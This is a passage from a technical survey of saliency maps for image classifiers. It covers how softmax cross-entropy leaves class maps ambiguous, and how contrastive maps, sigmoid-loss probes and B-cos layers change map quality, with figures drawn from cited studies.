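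Their main measure comes from network dissection rather than saliency maps. This method tests each unit of a layer against a collection of images with outlines for objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they kept the image regions where its activations were in the top 0.5% over the whole collection and compared these regions with each concept's outlines. If the shared area was more than 5% of the combined area, the unit counted as a detector of that concept. The one-hot network had 275 detectors in its last convolutional layer, compared with 219 for the network with smoothed labels and 312 for the distilled network.

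The breakdown fits their explanation less well than the totals. With distillation, object detectors went from 146 to 155 and scene detectors from 41 to 74, so scenes account for 33 of the 37 additional detectors. Part detectors fell from 22 to 15. Heavy label smoothing ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) also raised the number of scene detectors, to 81, though the uniform distribution it mixes in carries no information about class similarity. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a distilled student had 43 scene detectors at $T=1$ but 74 at $T=4$, where the targets are much flatter. The extra scene detectors could well come from soft targets in general. Object detectors are better evidence that class similarity matters, because smoothing cut them to 107 while most distillation settings raised them. But the gain was usually modest, and at $T=4$ and $\alpha=0.9$ the count fell to 137.

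Han and colleagues also compared the entropy of the networks' outputs within groups of related classes, where higher entropy means that more probability is spread over similar classes. The distilled and one-hot networks had nearly the same entropy (2.904 and 2.899), while the network trained with smoothed labels had a lower entropy of 2.604. These results are much stronger evidence that smoothing erases similarity between classes than that distillation adds it.

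Their main results and those of Czufarow and Babin are most directly comparable at $T=4$ and $\alpha=0.5$, which both papers used. At that setting, the number of detectors rose and all four map scores fell. The students differ in size and training, but the two results would be compatible even if they came from the same network. Detectors are counted one unit at a time, without regard to the head, while a Grad-CAM map sums the units' activations, weighted by their influence on one class's logit. For example, a unit that responds to snowy fields raises the detector count. If the junco logit depends on that unit, it also puts more of the junco map outside the bird, which lowers the map scores.

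*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) uses a measure closer to a saliency map. It counts the image regions whose information a network discards least. The hypothesis is that a distilled student will have more of these regions on the relevant object and fewer elsewhere.

Han and colleagues also tested saliency maps, and the results favoured distillation. They generated images of simple shapes in which they knew both the object's location and the detail that distinguished its class. Gradient maps of the distilled network had a precision of 0.35, against 0.30 for the one-hot network, and a recall of 0.58 against 0.50. They also removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels from a whole dataset, retrained a network on each version and compared the accuracies. The gap between the two accuracies was wider for the distilled network's rankings on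 all three datasets: 22.3 against 18.4 on MNIST, 4.4 against 3.4 on CIFAR-10, and 4.2 against 4.0 on CIFAR-100. This second test needs no outlines, so it avoids the main weakness of the mask scores. However, it measures whether the highly ranked pixels help a newly trained network predict the label, which can differ from whether the original network relied on them.

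## Why softmax cross-entropy does not fix a unique saliency map

Most saliency methods explain a single logit, but the cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding any number $\delta$ to every logit of a photograph gives

$$\frac{\exp(z_c+\delta)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k+\delta)} = \frac{e^{\delta}\exp(z_c)}{e^{\delta}\sum_k \exp(z_k)} = p_c$$

The factor $e^{\delta}$ cancels, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. This property is called shift invariance. The shift must be the same for all classes, but it can depend on what is in the photograph.

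A linear head can produce such a shift through its weights. Suppose someone adds the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class. The logits and class activation maps become

$$z'_c = (w_c+v)\cdot h = z_c + v\cdot h, \qquad M'_c(x,y) = M_c(x,y) + v\cdot f(x,y)$$

Every logit shifts by the same amount, $v\cdot h$, so the probabilities don't change. But each map gains the pattern $v\cdot f(x,y)$, which is strong wherever the features with large positive weights in $v$ are strong.

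### A worked example

A classifier for junco, chickadee and truck might have two feature channels, one that responds to the bird and one to the snowy background. A junco photograph is divided into four cells, with the bird in the first two and snow in the last two. The bird channel has the values (2, 2, 0, 0) and the snow channel has (0, 0, 2, 2), so each channel averages 1.

The head's weights are (2, 0) for junco, (0, 1) for chickadee and (0, −1) for truck. The logits are then 2, 1 and −1, and the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The junco map is (4, 4, 0, 0), which lies entirely on the bird.

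Adding (0, 3) to the weights of all three classes changes them to (2, 3), (0, 4) and (0, 2). Each logit rises by 3, to 5, 4 and 2, so the probabilities are still 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. But the junco map is now (4, 4, 6, 6). Its highest values are on the snow, so it would fail the pointing game, and the bird's share of the map has dropped from 100% to 40%.

The two heads give the same probabilities for every photograph, so no test of their predictions could distinguish them. Each map also correctly describes its own logit. In the second head, snow raises the junco logit but raises the chickadee logit more, so it makes "junco" less probable, which a map of the junco logit alone cannot show.

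### Demonstrations on real networks

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, extend the argument from the head to the whole network. They add the same arbitrary function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit. This changes each logit's input gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves the loss and its input gradient unchanged. One can therefore choose $g$ to change the logits' gradient maps almost arbitrarily without changing any predictions.

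Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradient maps of ordinary networks have recognisable structure because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. If so, $g$ changes the probability the network assigns to the image itself, but not the probability it assigns to each class given the image. They tested the idea with a training method called score matching.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. This moved the Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball", computed from the logits, from the ball to the top-left corner. The map for "maze" on the same photograph also covered that corner. The probabilities did not change,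 nor did Grad-CAM maps computed from them. The paper shows only a few images, but the probabilities stay the same for any image because adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax output.

Further training would not repair the altered network, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the added term is zero. Gradient descent therefore does not push the network to remove the connection or to create one.

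Gairola and colleagues demonstrated this with two linear probes on the same frozen backbone. They constructed the probes to give the same predictions and the same cross-entropy loss on every input. The LRP maps for the class "bighorn" still looked very different, and their grid pointing scores were 65.7% and 11.9%. This shows how much the maps can differ between probes with equal loss, but not how often training produces a probe whose maps localize poorly.

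Subtracting a large constant from every weight in the head lowers all of a photograph's logits by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change, but weights that were positive become negative. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) calls this "sign collapse". In the original worked example, subtracting 3 from every weight changes the junco weights from (2, 0) to (−1, −3) and the junco map from (4, 4, 0, 0) to (−2, −2, −6, −6). Since Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, its map would be blank for junco, even though the network still gives that class a probability of 0.705.

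Oh and Noh list sign collapse as a separate distortion from the additive shift, but mathematically it is the same shift with a negative constant. Softmax also depends on the differences between logits, not only on their order, as they say in places. Logits of 2, 1 and −1 have the same order as 20, 1 and −1 but give very different probabilities. The practical concern still holds, because if the zero point of the weights is arbitrary, you cannot tell from the sign alone whether a value on a map is evidence for or against a class.

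### How large the shared part is after ordinary training

In all of these demonstrations, the shift was chosen deliberately. Ordinary training starts from random weights and follows the gradients of the loss, which constrains the shift much more.

As the training step for the junco photograph showed, the head's gradients $(p_c - t_c)\,h$ sum to zero over the classes. If $\bar w$ is the mean of the $C$ weight vectors, one step of gradient descent therefore gives

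$$\bar w_{\text{new}} = \bar w - \frac{\eta}{C}\sum_c (p_c - t_c)\,h = \bar w$$

Training changes each class's weight vector but leaves the mean of these vectors at its initial value. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this as one of several conservation laws, which it proves for infinitely small steps and shows can break at the step sizes used in practice. The law for the mean holds at any step size because the gradients sum to exactly zero across classes at every step. It also holds with momentum, which only adds up past gradients.

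The initial value of the shared part is usually small. With 1,000 classes and independent random weights centred on zero, the standard deviation of a feature's mean weight across classes is about 1/32 of that of a single weight. With two classes the ratio is about 0.71, so a medical classifier with only "healthy" and "diseased" could keep a larger shared part.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, removes even that. With decay strength $\lambda$, each step multiplies $\bar w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the loss gradient does not counteract this. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, the settings Kunin and colleagues used for one of their networks, 100,000 steps would reduce $\bar w$ to about 37% of its initial size. Of all the heads that differ only by a shared vector, the one whose mean is zero has the smallest sum of squared weights. Cross-entropy is the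 same for all of these heads, so adding weight decay gives the zero-mean head the lowest total loss.

*Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) discusses how a learning rule can break a symmetry of the loss. Adam, a very common adaptive optimiser, does so here because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. In the three-class training step described earlier, the gradients for one feature were in the proportions −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, which sum to zero. Adam's first step ignores these sizes and moves every weight by the full learning rate $\eta$, up for junco and down for the other two classes, so the sum of the three weights falls by $\eta$.

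The imbalance grows with the number of classes. In a batch of 256 ImageNet photographs, at least 744 of the 1,000 classes are absent. If a feature is active in the batch and never negative, Adam's first step therefore lowers at least 744 of the feature's weights and raises at most 256. Later steps depend on averages over many batches, so the drift may slow or reverse, and how far it goes in a real network has to be measured.

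Gairola and colleagues trained their probes with Adam and without weight decay, so nothing kept the mean weight vector $\bar w$ near zero. Maps from their cross-entropy probes were spread widely over the image, and they hypothesize that shift invariance explains this. They tried binary cross-entropy as a remedy because it does not have this invariance. One could test the hypothesis directly by subtracting $\bar w$ from every class's weights in a trained probe and computing the maps again. No prediction would change, so any improvement in the maps would have to come from removing $\bar w$.

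For ordinary ImageNet networks, the best evidence comes from Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*. One version of their method replaces the logit in Grad-CAM by its difference from the mean of the other logits:

$$\Delta_c = z_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c} z_j = \frac{C}{C-1}\,(z_c - \bar z)$$

A shift shared by all classes cancels out of $\Delta_c$, so maps built from $\Delta_c$ would look different from Grad-CAM maps if a network's class weights had a large shared part. Piland and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on 5,000 validation images and four pretrained networks, after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1. They report that the maps match on networks that nobody has tampered with, as they would if the mean weight vector were near zero.

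They state that the gradient of one logit equals minus the sum of the others' gradients because softmax outputs sum to one. This reasoning is mistaken, since it applies to the gradients of the probabilities. For the logits of a linear head, the equality holds only when the mean weight vector is zero. Their measurements suggest this is nearly the case, so the equality would still hold approximately.

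Softmax cross-entropy alone leaves the saliency map ambiguous, but plain gradient descent with weight decay largely resolves this by shrinking the mean class weight vector $\bar w$ toward zero. When $\bar w$ is zero, the logits of every photograph have the same mean, and the map for a class shows the evidence for that class relative to the average of all classes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes are birds, and each bird class has a weight of 1 on a feather feature while the others have 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.05 leaves 0.95 for every bird class and −0.05 for every other class. The junco map will therefore be bright on the feathers, even though this feature does not help distinguish juncos from chickadees.

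This meaning is definite, but it differs from what most viewers would assume "evidence for junco" means. The maps of all 1,000 classes must sum to zero at every position, so evidence for one class is always evidence against others. Adding a few hundred bird classes could dim the feathers on the junco map even if the network had learned the same features.

### Explaining a comparison instead of a logit

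The obvious reply is to explain something that the shift cannot change. Softmax probabilities qualify, and so does any difference between two logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the gradient of a probability. In terms of its logarithm, their formula becomes

$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_{j\neq c} p_j\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_j)$$

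This is a sum of comparisons between class $c$ and each rival, each weighted by the rival's probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) likewise describes maps computed from the softmax output as weighted contrastive explanations.

However, the weights add up to only $1-p_c$. If the network assigns "junco" a probability of 0.999, the whole gradient shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, and small numerical errors can start to matter. Lerma and Lucas therefore think Grad-CAM may do better with logits, while methods that average gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients, may do better with probabilities. They also tried log probabilities in Grad-CAM and saw almost no difference from probabilities. For a single image, the two gradients differ only by the factor $p_c$, so the maps should be identical after rescaling.

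The log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, avoid the shrinking. Their gradient uses the same comparisons but with weights $p_j/(1-p_c)$, which always sum to one. Another version of DiffGradCAM subtracts a log-sum-exp of the other logits, so it explains the log-odds up to a constant. Piland and colleagues still prefer the mean when there are many classes, because they expect the log-sum-exp to track the largest of those logits and give noisier maps.

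In the worked example, these choices lead to different maps of the same photograph:

| What the map explains | Combined weights (bird, snow) | Each bird cell | Each snow cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junco logit, original head | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Junco logit after adding (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 4 | 6 |
| Junco minus the mean of the others | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Junco minus chickadee | (2, −1) | 4 | −2 |
| Junco minus truck | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 |
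| Log-odds of junco | (2, −0.76) | 4 | −1.5 |

The last four rows are the same for both heads, which removes the ambiguity between them. But the snow counts in favour of "junco" when the alternative is "truck", counts against it when the alternative is "chickadee", and contributes nothing when "junco" is compared with the mean. These maps measure different things, so none of them is the single correct map.

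*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?". In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) build on this distinction in a taxonomy with two axes. The first, frame of reference, separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". The second, level of detail, separates "Why husky?" from "Why dog?". They argue that viewers can easily misread a map if they don't know which question it answers. For example, fur texture might distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog and not a cat.

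The taxonomy treats "Why husky?" as a question with no alternative in view and lists Grad-CAM among the methods that answer it. That seems too generous for a classifier trained with softmax cross-entropy. The loss fixes only the differences between logits, so a map of the husky logit involves an implicit comparison, at best with the average class and at worst with whatever reference happened to result from training. "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" has a definite answer in such a network. So does "Why dog?" if the map explains the summed probability of all the dog breeds, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves that sum unchanged.

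Faithfulness tests need the same care. Suppose a deletion test removes the snow from the worked example, so that the snow channel falls to zero. The probability of "junco" rises from 0.705 to 0.787 with either head. The junco logit stays at 2 with the original head but drops from 5 to 2 with the shifted head, which would make the snow seem like important evidence for "junco". Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy in such tests rather than logits, and Elisha and colleagues compute all their contrastive scores from probabilities.

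Judging saliency maps by their effect on a class's probability is somewhat circular. Eriksson and colleagues point out that this test gives maps computed from that probability an obvious advantage over maps computed from the logit. A good score then confirms that the map and the test used the same quantity, but it is weaker evidence that this was the right quantity to explain.

Using probabilities does not make gradients reliable in general either. Srinivas and Fleuret add a rapidly oscillating term $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$, but it can change the gradient by an amount proportional to $m\epsilon$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases. The problem is not specific to softmax, since it affects the gradient of any function that can oscillate in this way. It is a less serious objection than the logit shift because the altered network is only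 almost equivalent to the original.

Using differences between logits seems to help saliency maps resist deliberate tampering. Piland and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks for one epoch to push their activation maps towards the edges of the image while preserving the networks' accuracy. They report that DiffGradCAM with the mean as its reference resisted this significantly better than Grad-CAM.

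### Maps that barely change with the class

A shared vector adds the same pattern to the map of every class. If that pattern is strong enough, the maps for different classes will look alike. Researchers have often observed similar maps across classes.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, computed LRP maps for a photograph containing a zebra and an elephant. The maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were almost the same, and each covered both animals. A contrastive version of LRP, which compares the relevance for one class with the relevance for others, produced a zebra map that covered only the zebra.

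Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, turned the observation into a test. For each photograph that a network had classified correctly, they computed one map for the network's most probable class and one for the runner-up, then measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their pixels. The test was lenient, since a method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%.

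On ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed the test with three of the four networks (ConvNeXt, ResNet-50 and VGG-19) and passed with DenseNet-201. Failing means only that the test did not show a median overlap below one half, but the p-value of 1 for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 suggests that their overlaps were well above one half.

Their own method, also called CASE, takes the gradient for the target class and removes the part that lies along the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with it. It passed with all four networks. In a deletion test on ResNet-50, the extra specificity made no significant difference. Removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by an average of 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM. On VGG-19, removing the pixels chosen by three other methods lowered confidence more than removing those chosen by CASE.

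CASE does not remove the ambiguity of the logits, however, because it uses a projection where DiffGradCAM uses a subtraction. In the worked example, with chickadee as the only contrast class, CASE leaves the junco weights at (2, 0). Adding (3, 0) to every class's weights changes no probability, but CASE then gives (0.5, −1.5) for junco, and so a different map.

The DenseNet result suggests that a shared weight component is not the main reason for the overlap. Grad-CAM passed when Williamson and colleagues computed the maps at the network's last convolution, but failed when they used the final normalisation layer. The head was the same in both cases, so a shared component in its weights cannot account for the difference. They attribute the pass to sparse, class-specific features in the last convolution. But that convolution outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach DenseNet-201's head,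 so its maps leave out most of the evidence, including most of whatever the classes share.

Two maps could also coincide for several other reasons. If the top two classes are husky and malamute, both may depend on the same dog's face, in which case faithful maps should overlap. One object dominates most of these photographs, which leaves few other places for evidence. The maps are also coarse. On a 7×7 grid, 5% of the area is about two and a half cells, so two maps that peak in the same cell will overlap heavily even if they differ elsewhere.

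A shared weight component is therefore one of several possible explanations. Subtracting the mean weight vector and then repeating the overlap test would show how much it contributes. It probably contributes little for ResNet-50, which was among the architectures on which Piland and colleagues found that subtracting the mean of the other logits reproduces Grad-CAM.

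## Training the classification layer with sigmoid losses

Softmax cross-entropy does not depend on the mean of the head's weight vectors, so one way to make the maps less ambiguous is to train the head with a loss that does. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) puts each logit through its own sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\sum_c \big[\, t_c \log \sigma(z_c) + (1-t_c)\log(1-\sigma(z_c)) \,\big]$$

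The target $t$ is the same one-hot vector as before, so the label cannot be the reason if a map changes when researchers swap one loss for the other.

### What BCE fixes and what it leaves open

The derivative for each logit is $\sigma(z_c) - t_c$, again prediction minus target, but the sigmoid outputs do not have to sum to one. Adding $\delta$ to every logit therefore changes the loss at the rate

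$$\frac{dL_{\text{BCE}}}{d\delta} = \sum_c \sigma(z_c) - 1$$

With 1,000 classes, raising every logit by the same amount $\delta$ lowers the loss term for the one class that is present and raises the terms for the 999 classes that are absent. For any photograph, the loss is lowest at exactly one value of $\delta$, where the sigmoid outputs sum to one.

The two heads in the earlier junco example, with logits of (2, 1, −1) and (5, 4, 2), both had a softmax cross-entropy of 0.35. Their BCE losses are 1.75 and 6.15. The second loss is higher because the second head gives chickadee and truck sigmoid outputs of 0.98 and 0.88. Training with BCE would push those two logits down.

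On a frozen backbone, the summed BCE loss also splits into an independent logistic regression for each class. If someone relabels the truck photographs as "pickup" and "lorry", the junco weights stay the same under BCE because those photographs are still negatives for "junco". The junco weights can change under softmax cross-entropy.

BCE still doesn't fully determine the map. Like cross-entropy, it depends on the logit, not on which parts of the picture produce it. The head's bias terms also add to the logit without appearing in the map. If a feature has about the same average value in every photograph, the head can lower a logit through that feature's weight, which darkens the map, or through the bias, which doesn't.

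Theory gives limited reason to prefer either loss. Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, prove that BCE also leads to neural collapse in the same idealised model, where the features are free variables. At the minimum of either loss, the head weights are equally spaced and sum to zero. The minima differ only in the bias. Without weight decay on the bias, cross-entropy has a line of equally good minima, while BCE has one. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) also finds that both losses can produce collapse when features are normalised, and reports that BCE does better on datasets with many rare classes and on images from classes outside the training set.

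In the idealised model, the mean weight vector is zero regardless of the loss, so no shared pattern distorts the maps. If BCE improves real maps, the reason must be something the model leaves out, such as frozen features or a head trained without weight decay, both of which were present in the main experiment on this question.

### Two probes on the same backbone

Gairola and colleagues took ResNet-50 backbones trained in five ways. One used ImageNet labels, three (MoCov2, BYOL and DINO) used unlabeled photographs, and one (CLIP) used pictures paired with text. They trained two linear probes on each frozen backbone for ImageNet classification, one with cross-entropy and one with BCE. Then they computed saliency maps with various methods and scored them mainly with the grid pointing game on 3×3 mosaics, where an evenly spread map scores 11%.

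The largest gains on ordinary backbones came with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP):

| Backbone training | Accuracy, CE probe | Accuracy, BCE probe | Grid score, CE probe | Grid score, BCE probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 71.2% | 70.6% | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 67.5% | 66.9% | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 70.1% | 69.3% | 48% | 66% |
| Supervised | 75.5% | 75.6% | 9% | 32% |

The score rose from 19% to 51% with CLIP. Changing the loss of a single linear layer changed the scores by 18 to 40 points. BCE lowered accuracy by less than one point for each of the three self-supervised backbones and did not lower it for the supervised one.

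Scores rose for Integrated Gradients and LIME as well as for LRP. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. With Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by how much it affects the class score, the gains on ordinary self-supervised backbones were smaller, at 1.8 points for MoCov2, 2.4 for BYOL and 11.7 for DINO.

The two probes should be compared on the same test images, but Gairola and colleagues did not quite do that. They built 500 mosaics separately for each model, using the photographs it classified correctly with the most confidence, and they excluded any case where a map had no positive values. Neither choice is likely to produce a gap of 40 points, but they could affect the gains of one or two points.

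The way the grid score treats negative values matters more. If a map has a value of 5 in the right tile and 3 in each of the other eight, the right tile holds 5/29 of the total, a score of 17%. Subtracting 2.9 everywhere leaves 2.1 in the right tile and 0.1 in each of the others, which raises the score to 72% without changing the differences between tiles. A loss that lowers the logits of absent classes can therefore raise the grid score by shifting the map's zero point, without changing which regions rank highest.

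Moving the zero point helps viewers who read positive values as evidence for the class, and it is roughly what Gairola and colleagues mean when they say that BCE calibrates the attributions. But it doesn't show that the BCE probe uses different features from the cross-entropy probe. Subtracting the mean weight vector from the cross-entropy probe, as suggested earlier, would show how much of the gain requires a new loss.

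### Boxes, transformers and deleted pixels

BCE's advantage is smaller on the energy pointing game, which measures how much of a map falls inside the object's box. On ordinary ResNet-50 backbones, the BCE probe scored higher in 9 of 12 combinations of backbone and method, with Grad-CAM as the exception. The improvement was larger for small objects.

Vision transformers divide the picture into patches and combine them through attention layers, and the CGW1 method passes relevance back through those layers. Switching the probe to BCE made CGW1's maps much better at keeping one class's evidence out of another class's tile, but only slightly better at staying on the object. On a supervised transformer, the grid score rose from 34% to 50%, while the share of the map inside the box rose from 26.4% to 28.2% for objects with boxes smaller than a quarter of the picture. With DINO, the grid score rose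 by about 12 points and the box score for small objects by 1.5. Accuracy changed little, from 73.2% to 72.8% for the supervised transformer and from 77.2% to 77.6% for DINO.

Gairola and colleagues report that BCE raised the grid score of Attention Rollout on transformers by 0.4 to 4.8 points. This is odd because Attention Rollout, as they describe it, multiplies together the attention matrices of the backbone. A map made this way cannot depend on the probe, since the backbone is frozen and the probe has no attention layers. Either the code they used somehow uses the class, or differences of this size can arise from the choice of images.

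They also ran a pixel deletion test that removed the least important pixels first, so a slower fall in confidence is better. The main text describes BCE probes as more stable for most backbones and methods, but the appendix reports that, on ordinary backbones, the advantage was consistent only for LRP and results for other methods were mixed.

Of the study's tests, this one comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but the BCE probe might lose confidence more slowly no matter which pixels are removed. Removing pixels in random order for both probes would separate the map's effect from the classifier's.

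### The exceptions

Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient did not improve consistently on ordinary backbones. Both improved on the supervised ResNet-50, Grad-CAM from 16% to 42% and Input×Gradient from 10% to 18%, but neither improved reliably on the self-supervised backbones. For MoCov2 and BYOL, Grad-CAM maps became more diffuse under BCE.

For Input×Gradient, Gairola and colleagues point to "shattered gradients", the tendency of gradients in deep ReLU networks to look like noise. For Grad-CAM, they cite earlier findings that it often highlights the background in self-supervised models.

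Given the Grad-CAM result, shift invariance is probably only part of the explanation. With a linear head, a Grad-CAM map is the feature grid weighted by the head's weights, so a large shared vector in those weights would distort the map directly. Removing that vector should therefore help Grad-CAM at least as much as LRP, but it didn't. The bias terms might also matter, because an ordinary probe can use them to lower the logits of absent classes without changing the Grad-CAM map. When Gairola and colleagues removed the biases from probes on B-cos backbones, the other family of networks they tested, Grad-CAM mostly did improve. As far as the study shows, nobody has tested the bias explanation.

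BCE's advantage may also depend on photographs having a single label. *Class Re-Activation Maps for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for photographs with several labels. It tries to get object outlines from image-level labels, and argues that BCE makes maps spill from one object onto another. If most photographs labelled "bicycle" also contain a person, the person is good evidence for "bicycle", and a separate yes-or-no loss for bicycles does not discourage the head from using that evidence. The paper proposes extracting the features under each class's map and training another layer on them with softmax cross-entropy, so that the classes compete. This improved the outlines on two standard datasets. The method changes the training input as well as the loss, so this is not a clean comparison, but it suggests that competition between classes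 can help when objects tend to appear together.

### B-cos layers

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the layers of the network so that its own computation yields a readable map. An ordinary unit computes $w^\top x$, which can be large because the input matches the weights or because the weights are long. A B-cos unit fixes the weight vector at length one, written $\hat w$, and reduces the output when input and weights point in different directions:

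$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x \;\, |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 1$ this is a linear unit. With $B = 2$ and an input of length 10, the output is 10 if the input points the same way as the weights. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, the B-cos unit gives 2.5, while a linear unit with the same weights would give 5. The output can never exceed the length of the input, and it equals that length only when the input and weights are aligned.

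For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number that scales a row of the weight matrix. Each layer then acts as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix $\mathbf{W}(x)$ with

$$z_c = [\mathbf{W}(x)]_c \cdot x$$

The B-cos map of class $c$ shows each pixel's term in this sum, and the terms add up exactly to the network's output for the class. This is a stronger guarantee than most post-hoc methods give, but it applies to one image at a time. $\mathbf{W}(x)$ depends on the image, so removing a pixel changes the weights on all the others, and the map does not show how much the logit would fall.

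Böhle and colleagues wanted a loss that directly rewards large outputs, because every layer has to align its weights with its input to produce the largest possible output. BCE does this because raising the correct logit lowers the loss regardless of the other logits' values. Softmax cross-entropy can also fall because the other logits drop, even if the correct logit doesn't rise.

A problem with BCE is that the network can also lower the loss by finding strong evidence against the absent classes. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) addresses this by adding a fixed bias of $\log\frac{1}{C-1}$ to every logit, where $C$ is the number of classes. For ImageNet the bias is −6.9, so a network output of zero already gives a probability of 1/1,000, and absent classes need almost no negative evidence. Networks with normalisation layers still tended to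 rely on negative evidence, so for ImageNet the paper sets the targets of the absent classes to $1/C$ instead of 0, which means the label is strictly no longer one-hot. The loss for these classes is then lowest when the network output is exactly zero.

Saliency maps from B-cos networks, which are built to be interpretable, also depend heavily on the loss used to train the last layer. Gairola and colleagues found that a BCE probe raised the grid score of B-cos maps from 43% to 80% for DINO, from 48% to 81% for MoCov2 and from 43% to 71% for BYOL. With a supervised B-cos backbone, the score rose from 15%, barely better than a uniform map, to 87%. The two methods that had been unreliable on ordinary backbones also improved on the supervised B-cos backbone, Input×Gradient from 15% to 65% and Grad-CAM from 14% to 72%. The researchers describe these gains as consistent across B-cos models in their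 main text, but list one exception in the appendix, Grad-CAM with DINO.

### Deeper heads

A linear probe can only add up a backbone's features. Self-supervised backbones are trained without class labels, and several classes may share the features that matter for each. If junco and chickadee share a feature for a short bill and another for grey feathers, a linear head that uses both features has to raise the class score somewhat when only one is present. A head with a hidden layer can learn a unit that responds to the combination.

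Gairola and colleagues trained heads with two and three B-cos layers, using BCE. They applied the head at every position of the feature grid before averaging, so the extra layers did not blur the location of the evidence. On ordinary ResNet-50 backbones explained with Integrated Gradients, moving from a linear head to a three-layer B-cos head had these effects:

| Backbone training | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, three B-cos layers | Grid score, linear | Grid score, three B-cos layers |
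|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 66.9% | 71.3% | 69% | 83% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83% | 85% |
| DINO | 70.6% | 73.1% | 70% | 89% |

On B-cos transformers trained with DINO, accuracy rose by 1.3 and 2.4 points, and the grid score rose by about 3. A few results moved slightly in the opposite direction, such as those for Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on the MoCov2 B-cos backbone.

Ordinary multi-layer heads also raised accuracy, but on ImageNet they often lowered the grid score. Gairola and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment. An ordinary hidden unit adds up its inputs, so one strong feature can activate it even when the rest of the pattern is missing, and that feature may be background that happens to appear with the class. A B-cos unit responds weakly to a partial match. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately, for example by varying $B$ in the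 head. It also has to account for their results on COCO and VOC, where photographs have several labels each and ordinary multi-layer heads usually put more of the map inside the object's box. The grid game and the box score measure different things, as the transformer results showed, so a head can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### A second head for the map

Replacing the head changes the classifier, which may be unwelcome in a network already in use. Oh and Noh keep the original softmax head and add a second head with the same architecture and new weights. They train the new head with a sigmoid loss while keeping the backbone and the softmax head frozen. At test time, the softmax head predicts the class, and the sigmoid head supplies the weights for that class's map. On ImageNet, this adds 5% to 21% to the training time and 14% to 19% to the time per image.

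Each photograph is a positive example for one class and a negative one for all the rest, so they weight the loss to balance the two. For a photograph of class $y$, with $s_c = \sigma(z_c)$,

$$L = -\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)\log s_y \;-\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c\neq y}\log(1-s_c)$$

With 1,000 classes the positive term counts 999 times as much as each negative term. The weighting moves the zero point of the logit. If a class is correct for a share $p$ of the photographs with certain features, the sigmoid output that minimises the loss satisfies

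$$\frac{s}{1-s} = (C-1)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so the logit is zero at $p = 1/C$. Under unweighted BCE it would be zero at $p = 1/2$. A positive logit in the balanced head thus means that the class is more likely than it would be by chance, which is much the same reference point that the fixed bias gives a B-cos network.

The weighting made a large difference to Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, a convolutional network whose head has several layers, Grad-CAM put a sufficiently accurate box around the object in 12% of ImageNet photographs with the unweighted sigmoid head, 49% with the softmax head and 59% with the balanced sigmoid head. For plain class activation maps (CAMs) on the same network, the unweighted loss did slightly better than the other two. Gairola and colleagues used the unweighted loss throughout, which may partly explain their mixed results with Grad-CAM.

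Before drawing the map, Oh and Noh also set all negative weights to zero. They present the method as recovering the sign of each feature's contribution, but the final map leaves out the negative contributions.

### Confidence after masking

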